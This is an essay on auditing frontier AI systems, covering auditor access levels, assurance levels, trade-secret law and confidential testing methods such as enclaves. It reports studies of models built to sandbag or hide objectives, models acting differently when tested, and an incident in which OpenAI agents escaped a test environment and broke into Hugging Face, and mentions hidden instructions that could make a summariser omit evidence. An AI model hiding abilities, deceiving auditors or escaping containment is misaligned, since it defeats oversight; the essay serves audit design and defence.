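Casper and colleagues argued early on that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had involved only black-box access and a few documents such as model cards. The paper surveys what researchers could do with more. For example, many of the best attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. An auditor with white-box access could attack the closed model directly.

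Another of their examples concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare its answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's activations differ between the two groups. If a classifier cannot distinguish the groups from the activations, this is stronger evidence that the model will not pander to users' politics.

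Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, data and the results of internal tests. Knowing what the company has already tested helps auditors choose different tests, and knowing how it built the model helps them trace a fault to its cause. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that audits that need more scrutiny need more access. The paper reviews techniques and does not compare auditors who had different access to the same system. It shows that white-box access allows more kinds of test, but not how often those tests would change an audit's result.

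Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. They compare it to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. Black-box tests give evidence about the actual system, and the same test can work on models with different designs. Cen and Alur acknowledge that these tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. But they think that auditors often don't need to see the whole development process, and that the more auditors see, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system.

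To decide how much more an auditor needs, they treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Take a rule that a hiring tool may not select one group much more often than another. If the tool selects a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, and the rule allows a gap of η, then the tool complies when

|p₁ − p₂| − η ≤ 0.

If the tool selects 30% of one group and 22% of the other, and the rule allows a gap of 5 percentage points, the tool exceeds the limit by 3 points and breaks the rule. But the auditor sees only a sample, so they have to decide how strong the evidence must be. If they presume that the tool complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the company gains by handing over as little data as possible, whereas if they presume that it does not comply, the company has to produce enough evidence to prove that it does.

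New York City's Local Law 144 mandates bias audits of hiring software. Its rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" result but do not specify whether the audit should presume compliance or noncompliance. Cen and Alur point out that a test that presumes compliance can never confirm it with statistical significance. A small sample may show no bias only because it is too small to detect any. An audit standard would have to settle who has the burden of proof before it could set how much access an auditor needs.

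### How much do findings change with access?

The results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor's questions get the same treatment as a customer's. Cen and Alur wrote that the match is guaranteed, but a developer could send back a false answer, or a model could behave differently when it detects a test.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) have since tested the effect of access directly. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model each network could see, how many queries it could make and the network's size.

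On one task, the networks estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller networks. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs more of them.

Another task was to catch a developer who reported the model's answer to a different question. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, networks given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. The score rose as the researchers gave them more of the model's internal workings, and the layer closest to the input added useful information even when the networks already had the other layers.

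The last task, run on four large language models, was to detect whether a reply was a lie. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internal layers, the networks scored 0.90 on average. With access to one layer, they scored 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing. This is encouraging for a company with secrets to protect, because it can show an auditor the activations of one layer without showing the parameters.

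The networks did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. Even with the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access sometimes made them worse. The fairness and false-answer tasks also used tiny models with five inputs, so the figures do not apply to a commercial chatbot. The access an auditor needs probably depends on the question there too.

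Human auditors have struggled even with good access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some designed to hide their abilities during tests, and another team tried to identify which ones. When the auditors could question the models and view their activations, they classified one of the five correctly. When they could also fine-tune the models, they got two right, still worse than chance. Fine-tuning brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the honest models, which caused false alarms. The study tested only one auditing team on five models, which the other team had built to fool it.

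In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent acted as the auditor and tried to identify behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. It did best with elaborate black-box tools. White-box tools raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made little difference on another. But Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with the model's parameters and training data found a hidden objective that a team with black-box access missed. The training data may have helped as much as the parameters. These results weaken the idea that white-box access always produces a better audit. There is still a reason to grant it, because auditors cannot develop better white-box tools for commercial models if they can never inspect the models' internals.

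### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They suggest AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
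|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, auditors test one system through an interface. They can try several versions, read the model's reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also get an organisation chart, some documents and written statements about training, which they take largely at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious failures in the safeguards. They can also rule out a few simple mistakes, such as treating a test of the model as a test of the whole product.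 They cannot rule out undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment or abilities that take more skill to uncover, and in some other fields a review this limited would not count as an audit.

AAL-2 adds gray-box access, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions, and interviews across the company. Auditors still use the company's documents to guide their work, but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness, selective reporting of favourable results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas they examine. They have to assume that those areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

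At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access to all models, can see all the training data, and have the authority to examine any decision. They check every important part of the company's safety case (its structured argument that a system is safe) instead of relying on the company's statements. Continuous monitoring should reveal changes that make an earlier finding out of date. Auditors could rule out most concealment, including large secret training runs, but not a very sophisticated fraud that corrupted the monitoring.

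At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can, so they give its statements almost no weight. Several independent teams inspect buildings at short notice, test hardware for tampering and use logs that nobody can secretly alter. These checks should detect even small hidden training runs. The remaining risks are an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

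They consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now. Both depend on a reliable account of all the computing power a company uses, which is technically hard to produce. AAL-3 also needs automatic monitoring across the company and a way to pay auditors that does not depend on the company being audited. AAL-4 needs ways to verify hardware and logs that would hold up against determined cheating. The secure test environments that might protect a company's secrets had run only on small, non-commercial systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to host embedded evaluators, but working inside a company does not by itself give them the authority to examine everything.

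The scale gives one grade to a whole audit, but readers would learn more from a separate grade for each conclusion. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor with black-box access and plenty of queries could measure a fairness gap well but could not tell whether the developer had faked the answers.

### An example: safeguards against biological weapons

Suppose a company claims that the safeguards in every product it sells block help with biological weapons. Its products are a chatbot, an interface for software developers and a version of its model that it has adapted for a drug company's researchers.

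An AAL-1 auditor tests the chatbot for three weeks. The model gives some dangerous answers with the filters off and none with them on. The auditor can conclude that the filters make a difference and that the tests found no way past them. The auditor can't conclude anything about the other two products, which it has not tested. If a dangerous answer had got through the filters, the auditor could have rejected the whole claim, since one failure in one product is enough.

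At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's biology tests and confirms that the tested chatbot is the one on sale. In the release records, the auditor finds a message approving weaker filters for the drug company because the normal ones had blocked legitimate research. The auditor tests that version, gets a dangerous answer, and reports that the claim is false. If the weaker filters had blocked such answers, the auditor could have said that the safeguards worked in the products examined, but not that they worked in every product.

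An AAL-3 auditor builds a list of products independently of the company's own and compares it with records of computing power and of which models are running where. If the list is complete and every product passes, the auditor can support a claim about every product. Monitoring would show if someone weakened a filter the following month. At AAL-4, the auditor could defend the same conclusion to someone who suspected the company of running a hidden version on unrecorded computers.

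No level proves that the safeguards will always block such requests, because an attacker may find a method that nobody has tried. White-box attacks at the higher levels make the tests harder to pass, but auditors can still honestly claim only that the safeguards blocked every attack they tried. They can state any of these conclusions without publishing the test questions, the filter settings or the drug company's name.

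### What a board could standardise

A board could set minimum access for each kind of conclusion, so that an auditor who lacked the access could not publish the conclusion. The evidence so far suggests a list something like this:

| Conclusion | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| The product can fail in this way | Black-box queries |
| The product treats two groups similarly | Many black-box queries, plus a check that the answers are genuine |
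| The tests found no sign of a dangerous ability | A version without safeguards, plus fine-tuning |
| The safeguards withstood the tests | The version on sale, with safeguards on and off |
| Staff followed the release procedure | Decision records and interviews |
| The claim holds for every product | A full list of products, checked against logs |

Such a list should name specific items, since "gray-box" has no agreed meaning. Hurel and colleagues come close with a table that links access levels to items such as filters, system prompts and evaluation results. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported. A board could also base auditors' access on the access that a company's employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, describes draft EU rules under which the Commission's own evaluations could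 involve every level of access that a provider gives its staff. A company would find this standard harder to get around than a fixed list, but it would expose far more than many audits need.

The board would have to revise the minimums as models change. In the lie-detection experiment, the score without any view of the model's internals ranged from 0.78 for one language model to 0.91 for another, so a minimum that suited one could be too low for the other.

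The board could also require auditors to state what they asked for and did not get. Outsiders who investigate an incident usually begin with black-box access and need the company's cooperation to go further, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three METR researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved. Readers who know these limits can judge how far to rely on the findings.

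A standard entry for each refusal might list the kind of evidence withheld, the company's reason, and the conclusions the auditor had to narrow or drop as a result. The entry would not need to describe the secret. For example, "The company withheld training logs for one model" would show customers what the auditor could not check while revealing very little to competitors.

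## Does showing a secret to an auditor put it at risk in law?

A company usually keeps legal protection for a trade secret it shows to an auditor who has promised confidentiality, and it can sue if the auditor leaks the secret. But a badly drafted agreement or careless handling can end that protection. The law is less settled when an audit report reaches a government agency, when a statute requires publication, or when an auditor finds a danger or a crime.

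### The legal tests

The United States and the EU adopted major trade secret laws within a month of each other in 2016. American companies had relied mainly on state law, which in nearly every state follows a model statute called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The new American law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, also lets them sue in federal court.

Under federal law, almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret (U.S. Code, *§1839. Definitions*, 2021). The information must also have actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means. The Uniform Act's test is much the same. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, divides the test into secrecy, reasonable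 measures and value.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has the same three elements. Before the directive, protection varied markedly between member states, according to Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (2026). The National Law Review's *Protections Afforded by EU Trade Secrets Directive* traces the European wording to a World Trade Organisation agreement and notes that it closely resembles the Uniform Act. A board could therefore probably write one model agreement for both the United States and the European Union.

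The parameters of a frontier model easily pass the test if the company guards them, and so does a training method that competitors have not worked out. The fact that a chatbot runs on a neural network does not pass, because it is common knowledge. The Directive also excludes trivial information and the ordinary skills that employees pick up at work.

Trade secret law does not stop anyone from discovering a secret independently or from reverse engineering a product they obtained lawfully. This matters for audits because an auditor who sends a model thousands of queries may work out things that nobody disclosed. In the EU, a contract can forbid reverse engineering. An audit agreement should cover what the auditor infers as well as what the company hands over.

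### How a duty of confidentiality preserves a secret

A company loses its property right in a secret if it tells people who have no duty to protect it, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Telling people who do have such a duty leaves the right intact, which is why a company can share secrets with its own engineers.

An auditor who breaches that duty by publishing the secret, or by using it to advise another developer without revealing it, has misappropriated it under US law. A competitor that gets the secret from the auditor is also liable if it knew or had reason to know that the auditor was breaching a duty of confidentiality. The EU's rules are similar.

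Deliberate theft can be a crime. The U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage* sets a maximum of 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, and the next section sets a maximum of 10 years for stealing one to benefit anyone else except the owner. Careless auditors would not normally face these charges, because both offences require intent or knowledge.

If the law requires an audit, the auditor does not need the company's consent to see its secrets. The European Union's Directive treats acquiring a secret as lawful wherever EU or national law requires or allows it, and gives statutory audits as an example. The auditor still has a duty of confidentiality.

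A company can lose trade secret protection in several ways. It might let the auditor start work before anyone has signed a confidentiality agreement. The agreement might bind the audit firm but not its subcontractors, or expire after two years while the secret is still valuable. An auditor might paste a confidential document into a public chatbot to get a summary. *AI Practices To Protect Trade Secrets Amid Unstable Case Law* (Collings, 2026) says a growing body of law indicates that putting proprietary information into public AI tools may undermine its protection.

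The Directive does not specify which steps count as reasonable care, and Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive* looks to decisions by national courts for guidance. A company that had followed a board's standard terms could point to that as evidence of reasonable care.

The law cannot restore secrecy once a trade secret has been published. Under the Directive, a court should lift an order against using information if it becomes public through no fault of the person bound by the order. If an auditor posts a training method online, the developer can sue the auditor but probably cannot stop every competitor who reads the method from using it.

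### When an audit report reaches a government agency

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential. A company can therefore ask an agency to withhold an audit report even if the report is not a trade secret. State agencies have their own public-records laws, and the AI laws that states passed in 2026 have their own confidentiality provisions.

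The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* describes how the meaning of "confidential" changed. From 1974, courts asked whether publication would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get similar information in the future. They later applied a test that was easier to meet to information that companies had submitted voluntarily.

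The change came in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. The department released the names and addresses of over 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a trial, a judge found the predicted harm speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department did not appeal, so a grocery trade group appealed instead.

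The Supreme Court ruled for the grocers and rejected the competitive-harm test. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is required.

Three justices disagreed in part. The Department of Justice's case summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), quotes Justice Breyer's view that publication must also cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, so embarrassment alone would not be enough. Under the majority's rule, an agency may be able to withhold an audit report that is merely embarrassing if the company keeps such reports private and the agency has promised to do the same.

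An agency can largely avoid this problem by deciding early what it will publish. According to the Department of Justice's guidance, information loses its confidential status if the agency said it would publish the information before the company submitted it. A regulator could announce that it will publish every audit's conclusions but keep the supporting evidence confidential. If the regulator says nothing, a court might infer a promise of confidentiality from how it has treated similar records.

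The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private organisations, so a private standards board could refuse public requests for its files, though files it passed to a federal agency could be requested there. A board inside a federal agency would have to answer requests for its records. This favours a private board if protecting secrets matters more than letting outsiders check the board's work, and a public board otherwise.

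### When a law requires publication

In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered when publication becomes a "taking", for which the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit before selling its pesticides. A 1978 law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish much of this data and, under certain conditions, use it to assess competitors' products.

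The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that the company's claim depended on what it could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law then provided | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule on publishing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A promise to keep designated trade secrets confidential | Yes |
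| After 30 September 1978 | Permission to publish much of the safety data | No |

Before 1972, a separate statute made it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. The Court held that this statute did not promise Monsanto confidentiality, since a later law could authorise disclosure. After 1978, Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell. The conditions only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Even for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation, and the lower court had been wrong to block the law.

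A legislature that wants some audit results published should therefore say so before companies submit anything. If it promises secrecy and later changes its mind, the government may have to compensate them. Farley and Lansang suggest that Congress avoid promising protection in advance. But a regulator that relies on voluntary cooperation may learn less if it promises nothing, and the majority in *Argus Leader* recognised that assurances can encourage companies to share information. Promising secrecy for the evidence but not the conclusions would address both concerns reasonably well.

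AI developers might argue that their position differs from Monsanto's. The Court rejected the claim over the oldest data partly because the pesticide industry had long been regulated, so a company should have expected that the government might one day require disclosure. That argument is harder to make against a developer that built its first models when there were few rules specific to AI.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has begun to test the question in court. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. xAI sued in December 2025. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* lists its objections, which include an unconstitutional taking of trade secrets and compelled speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law. Loring (2026) stresses that the judge found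 only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law was constitutional.

AB 2013 requires xAI to publish information. A law that made xAI show the same information to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality would be harder to challenge as a taking. The Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because exclusive access to it gives the owner an advantage over competitors. The owner keeps that advantage if the auditor keeps the information secret and uses it only for the audit.

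Companies have even less room to resist disclosure under EU law, because the EU's Directive does not affect laws that require them to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest.

### When an auditor finds a crime or a danger

The Defend Trade Secrets Act includes an immunity for whistleblowers. Senator Patrick Leahy explained that the immunity protects confidential disclosures to law enforcement or a lawyer. The law firm Troutman says it is meant to stop employers from bullying whistleblowers with lawsuits.

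U.S. federal law protects individuals from liability under federal or state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), which concerned disclosures to lawyers, appears to be the first case in which a court relied on the immunity to dismiss a claim, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

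If an auditor discovers that a company illegally lied to a regulator about its safety tests, the auditor can take the records to a government official, even if they reveal how the company trained its model. The immunity would not cover giving them to a newspaper or a private standards board. It applies to individuals, so an audit firm cannot safely assume it is covered. It also covers only liability under trade secret law, so the company might still try to sue for breach of contract.

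A bigger gap is that some dangers break no law. If an auditor finds that a chatbot gives useful help with a biological weapon, and no statute forbids the company from selling it, there may be no violation to report. The EU's exception is wider because it also protects people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing, if they act to protect the general public interest, and it does not limit whom they may tell. But a model's unexpected ability is not necessarily anyone's misconduct. In both places, an audit agreement should state whom the auditor may warn about a lawful but serious danger.

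Employers must mention the US immunity in confidentiality agreements with their employees, who for this purpose include individual contractors and consultants. A company that omits the notice cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the person it failed to tell.

### Other reasons for keeping information private

AI companies also withhold information from the public for reasons unrelated to trade secrets, and an auditor may need to see everything they withhold.

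| Information | Whom secrecy protects | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A trade secret, such as a training method | The company | Keep confidential while it remains secret and valuable |
| A security-sensitive detail, such as a working attack on a biology filter | The public | Withhold until publication is safe |
| Personal data, such as customers' chats | The people concerned | Remove names and limit what the auditor sees |
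| Embarrassing facts, such as directors ignoring a failed test | The company's reputation | No protection on this ground alone |

A company can give up its own trade secrets, but it cannot waive its customers' privacy on their behalf. Details of a security flaw may deserve protection even if they have no commercial value, though perhaps only until the company fixes the flaw. If other companies' models have the same flaw, the auditor may have to keep the details secret until those companies have fixed it too.

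Farley and Lansang warn that the workings of some AI systems may be both trade secrets and matters of national security, and that reporting them to a regulator could give foreign adversaries a new place to look for them. They recommend secure systems for sending and storing this material.

Embarrassing information can be hard to classify because it may also have commercial value. A record of failed training experiments, for example, could save a competitor months of work. The Directive's preamble describes commercial value broadly enough to include harm to a company's business or financial interests, so a company might argue that an unfavourable safety finding qualifies. A practical test is whether a competitor could use the information to build a better product or only to criticise the company. If it could only be used for criticism, the company should have to publish it or find another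 reason for secrecy.

### Do AI companies claim too much?

Lawyers disagree about how much of an AI developer's work should count as secret. An article in Lawfare describes increasingly broad trade secret claims in other industries, covering fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workplace diversity figures, and algorithms that US courts use in sentencing. According to the article, the scope for such claims in AI is likely to be just as open-ended. It also warns that even legitimate redactions could remove so much from a developer's safety protocol that the public could not assess the risks.

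Farley and Lansang cite the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that the state grants trade secret rights and can limit them in the public interest. In 1937, the Supreme Court upheld a law that made fertiliser producers print a chemical analysis on each package. Farley and Lansang compare AI systems to such formulas, though they concede that courts and legislatures will not adopt Kapczynski's view immediately. They also note that an appeals court ruled against a law on disclosing cigarette ingredients in 2002. A label with a few percentages also reveals much less than instructions for training a frontier model. The comparison supports access for auditors better than it supports full publication.

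The companies reply that secrecy makes their work valuable. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI as calling its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI argues that developers invest heavily in finding good data because a model's performance depends heavily on the data's quality and uniqueness. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI also argues AB 2013 would give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods.

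This is a serious argument against publishing a detailed list of data sources. It is less convincing against the high-level summary that California requires. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law*, calls the law "modest on its face". The argument hardly applies to disclosure to an auditor bound to secrecy, although leaks are still a risk.

Some have proposed curbing excessive secrecy claims by exempting subjects of major public interest from trade secret law. Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, expect such exemptions to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. This suggests that a board should judge claims passage by passage instead of declaring whole subjects open or closed.

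Auditors may also claim too much secrecy. Farley and Lansang expect some to treat their methods as trade secrets, especially if they use their own AI tools. Other auditors could not then repeat their work. A licensing scheme could require auditors to disclose some of their methods.

### What a model agreement should say

A board's model agreement would need to protect the company without preventing the auditor from reporting problems. These rules suggest the following clauses:

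- Everyone who will see confidential material signs before receiving it. This includes subcontractors and anyone who later inspects the audit for the board.
- The auditor may use the material only for the audit, and may not train a model on it or put it into an AI tool that the company has not approved. The same limits apply to anything confidential that the auditor works out through testing.
- The company marks what is confidential and gives a reason for each item, such as trade secrecy, security or privacy. Embarrassment is not an acceptable reason. The agreement names who will settle disputes over redaction.
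- The duty does not cover information that is already public or that the auditor obtained lawfully elsewhere.
- Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain secret, even after the audit ends. Security details have a date for review.
- The auditor returns or destroys the material afterwards, except for a secure record that lets the board check the work.
- Before a report goes to an agency, the parties separate the public conclusions from the confidential evidence and ask the agency for a written assurance that covers the evidence. The company hears about any request to release it.
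- The agreement includes the notice of whistleblower immunity. The company also promises not to sue the auditor or the audit firm for breach of contract over a report that the immunity would protect if an individual made it.
- The auditor may warn a named government body, in confidence, about a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law. The company gets a short time to respond first, unless the delay would itself be dangerous.

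The agreement should also specify who pays for a leak. But the parameters of a frontier model could be worth far more than a small nonprofit auditor or its insurer could pay, so a company will want to make copying them physically difficult as well as illegal.

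## How can an auditor test a system without taking its secrets away?

A company can let auditors read a document without giving them a copy, and test a model without giving them its parameters. The methods for doing this range from locked rooms to cryptography. Other industries routinely give outsiders this kind of limited access. Brundage and colleagues point to mergers, where a buyer has to study a company's confidential records before anyone knows whether the sale will go through. They estimate the cost of a whole audit but not of each method, so staff time is the best guide to the cost of the simpler ones.

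### Reading rooms and cleared teams

A reading room is a place on the company's premises where auditors can study secret material but not remove it. The auditors send a list of the documents they want, and the company loads them onto computers with no internet connection. The auditors leave their phones outside and take notes as they read. A company employee checks the notes for trade secrets before the auditors go home.

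A supervised reading room suits documents, source code and release records, and it costs little apart from travel and supervision. But auditors will still remember some of what they read, which may be enough to reproduce a clever training method. If the company monitors the room's computers, it can also see which documents interest the auditors and prepare its staff for the interviews. The room contains only what the company put there, so auditors should pick some documents at random from a full index instead of accepting a prepared folder. A company can issue monitored laptops instead, which saves travel, but an auditor could photograph the screen.

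The company may limit access to its most valuable secrets to one or two members of the audit team. They pass a background check, sign a stricter confidentiality agreement, and share only their conclusions with their colleagues. Suppose a developer claims that it removed instructions for making pathogens from its training data. A cleared auditor reads the filtering code, confirms that it ran on all the data, and reports only that, so the rest of the team never learns how the filter works or where the data came from.

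Keeping the audit team small reduces the number of people who could leak a secret, but also the number who could spot a mistake. Vetting auditors takes time, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of the material. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing the secrets among several auditors, but the auditors may then miss faults in how the parts fit together. If one auditor knows that a filter works only on English text, and another knows that the product accepts forty languages, neither will see the problem.

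### Auditors with rival clients

An audit firm that works for two AI developers could carry ideas from one to the other without meaning to. To prevent this, the firm can give each client a separate team and separate file storage, log who opens which file, and make staff wait, perhaps for a year, before they join a competitor's audit.

These barriers keep each client's secrets from the other, but the firm needs enough specialists for two teams, which a nonprofit with a dozen staff may not have. The barriers are weakest at the senior level, where one person often supervises both teams.

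Barriers between an audit firm's teams can also block useful warnings. If one team finds a new way past its client's safeguards, another client's model may have the same weakness, but the first team can't tell the team auditing that model. A board could let each firm appoint someone to pass on such warnings after removing anything that reveals the first client's methods.

### Tests that the company runs

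The company can also keep the model and run the auditor's test itself. The auditor hands over the questions, settings and scoring rule only after the company has stated which version it will test. The auditor watches the run, collects every answer as well as the final score, and asks the company to rerun a few randomly chosen questions.

If the company runs the auditor's questions on its own machines, the model's parameters never leave those machines. The auditor can still ask for some white-box evidence, such as the activations of one layer. The company's engineers have to spend time running the tests, and the auditor can't safely reuse the questions, because the company could train its next model on them.

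The main weakness is that the auditor sees the system's answers but not the system itself, so a dishonest company could run a safer model than the one it named, or alter the answers. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, automated auditors that saw only yes-or-no answers could not detect faked ones. This method therefore suits audits at the lower two AI Assurance Levels, which assume the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

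### Remote environments where code goes in and results come out

In a controlled remote environment, the auditor writes a program and sends it to a server that holds the model or the data. A reviewer reads the program to check that it won't copy anything secret. The server runs the program, the reviewer checks the output, and only approved results go back to the auditor.

Auditors can do more here than in a reading room, since they can search millions of log entries without reading any of them. But the company has to build the environment and supply reviewers, and every new question means another wait. A program could also hide secrets in output that looks harmless, and a tired reviewer might miss them. Conversely, a reviewer who works for the company might block a result because it is embarrassing. The two sides can reduce that risk by agreeing on the form of the output before the program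 runs, for example one score per test and twenty sample answers. The reviewer then checks only that the output has that form.

Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried PySyft, a system for this kind of work built by the nonprofit OpenMined. They ran it on Nvidia H100 chips with hardware protection for both sides' secrets, but only with small models not in commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting hosted by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, explains that such a set-up is appealing because the developer does not have to share its model and the auditor does not have to share its tests, some of which may be classified.

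### AI systems as summarisers

Some material, such as a year of internal messages, is too sensitive to show an auditor and too long for anyone to read. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or paraphrase it without the sensitive details.

The auditor and the company would first agree on a model and its instructions. The model would run on the company's machines and answer questions such as "Did anyone object to this release, and what happened next?" The company would check the answer for secrets before the auditor received it.

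Having a model summarize the messages probably costs little compared with paying people to read them. But the model might miss an objection that an engineer phrased politely, or repeat a secret in its summary. Someone could also hide instructions in the files for the model to leave things out. Auditors could test for omissions by adding a few invented objections to the files and checking whether the model finds them, and by reading a random sample of the originals in a reading room. The *AViD* report lists confidential analysis by AI among the open research questions, so for now auditors should use summaries to decide where to look and not as their only evidence.

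### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted while a program runs. Even the computer's owner should be unable to read the program's data or interfere with it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for running a confidential audit inside an enclave.

Their method relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The audit runs as follows:

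1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. The enclave starts up from software that anyone can inspect, and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the software and the key.
3. The company and the auditor each check the signature. The company then encrypts its model and sends it in, and the auditor does the same with the test. Neither can see what the other sent.
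4. The enclave runs the test in isolation and produces a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a second statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

The signed statement shows which model took which test and how it scored. The auditor can reuse the questions because the company never sees them.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors with limited memory, so the team had to compress the model. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU). Using the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that 48-fold increase came from using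 ordinary processors, since the same number of processor cores cost $2.61 without an enclave.

Compression also affected what the audit measured. The compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9%. An enclave can certify that a small model is a compressed copy of a large one, but not that the two behave alike.

The slowdown from using an enclave has since fallen sharply, because newer GPUs have enclaves of their own. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) put the loss on the newer B200 at 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology.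 *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports a loss of about 10% on one recent Nvidia chip and 26% on another, the B300, with the same standard software. The GPUs calculated at their usual speed, but data moved more slowly between them and the rest of the computer. Even the largest of these losses is tolerable for an audit, since a test that normally takes ten hours would take under seventeen at a 40% loss of speed.

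Model size is a bigger obstacle. The May 2026 *AViD* report judged existing enclaves impractical for the most powerful models, which need several terabytes of memory. The B300 may help because it lets one confidential user work across several linked GPUs.

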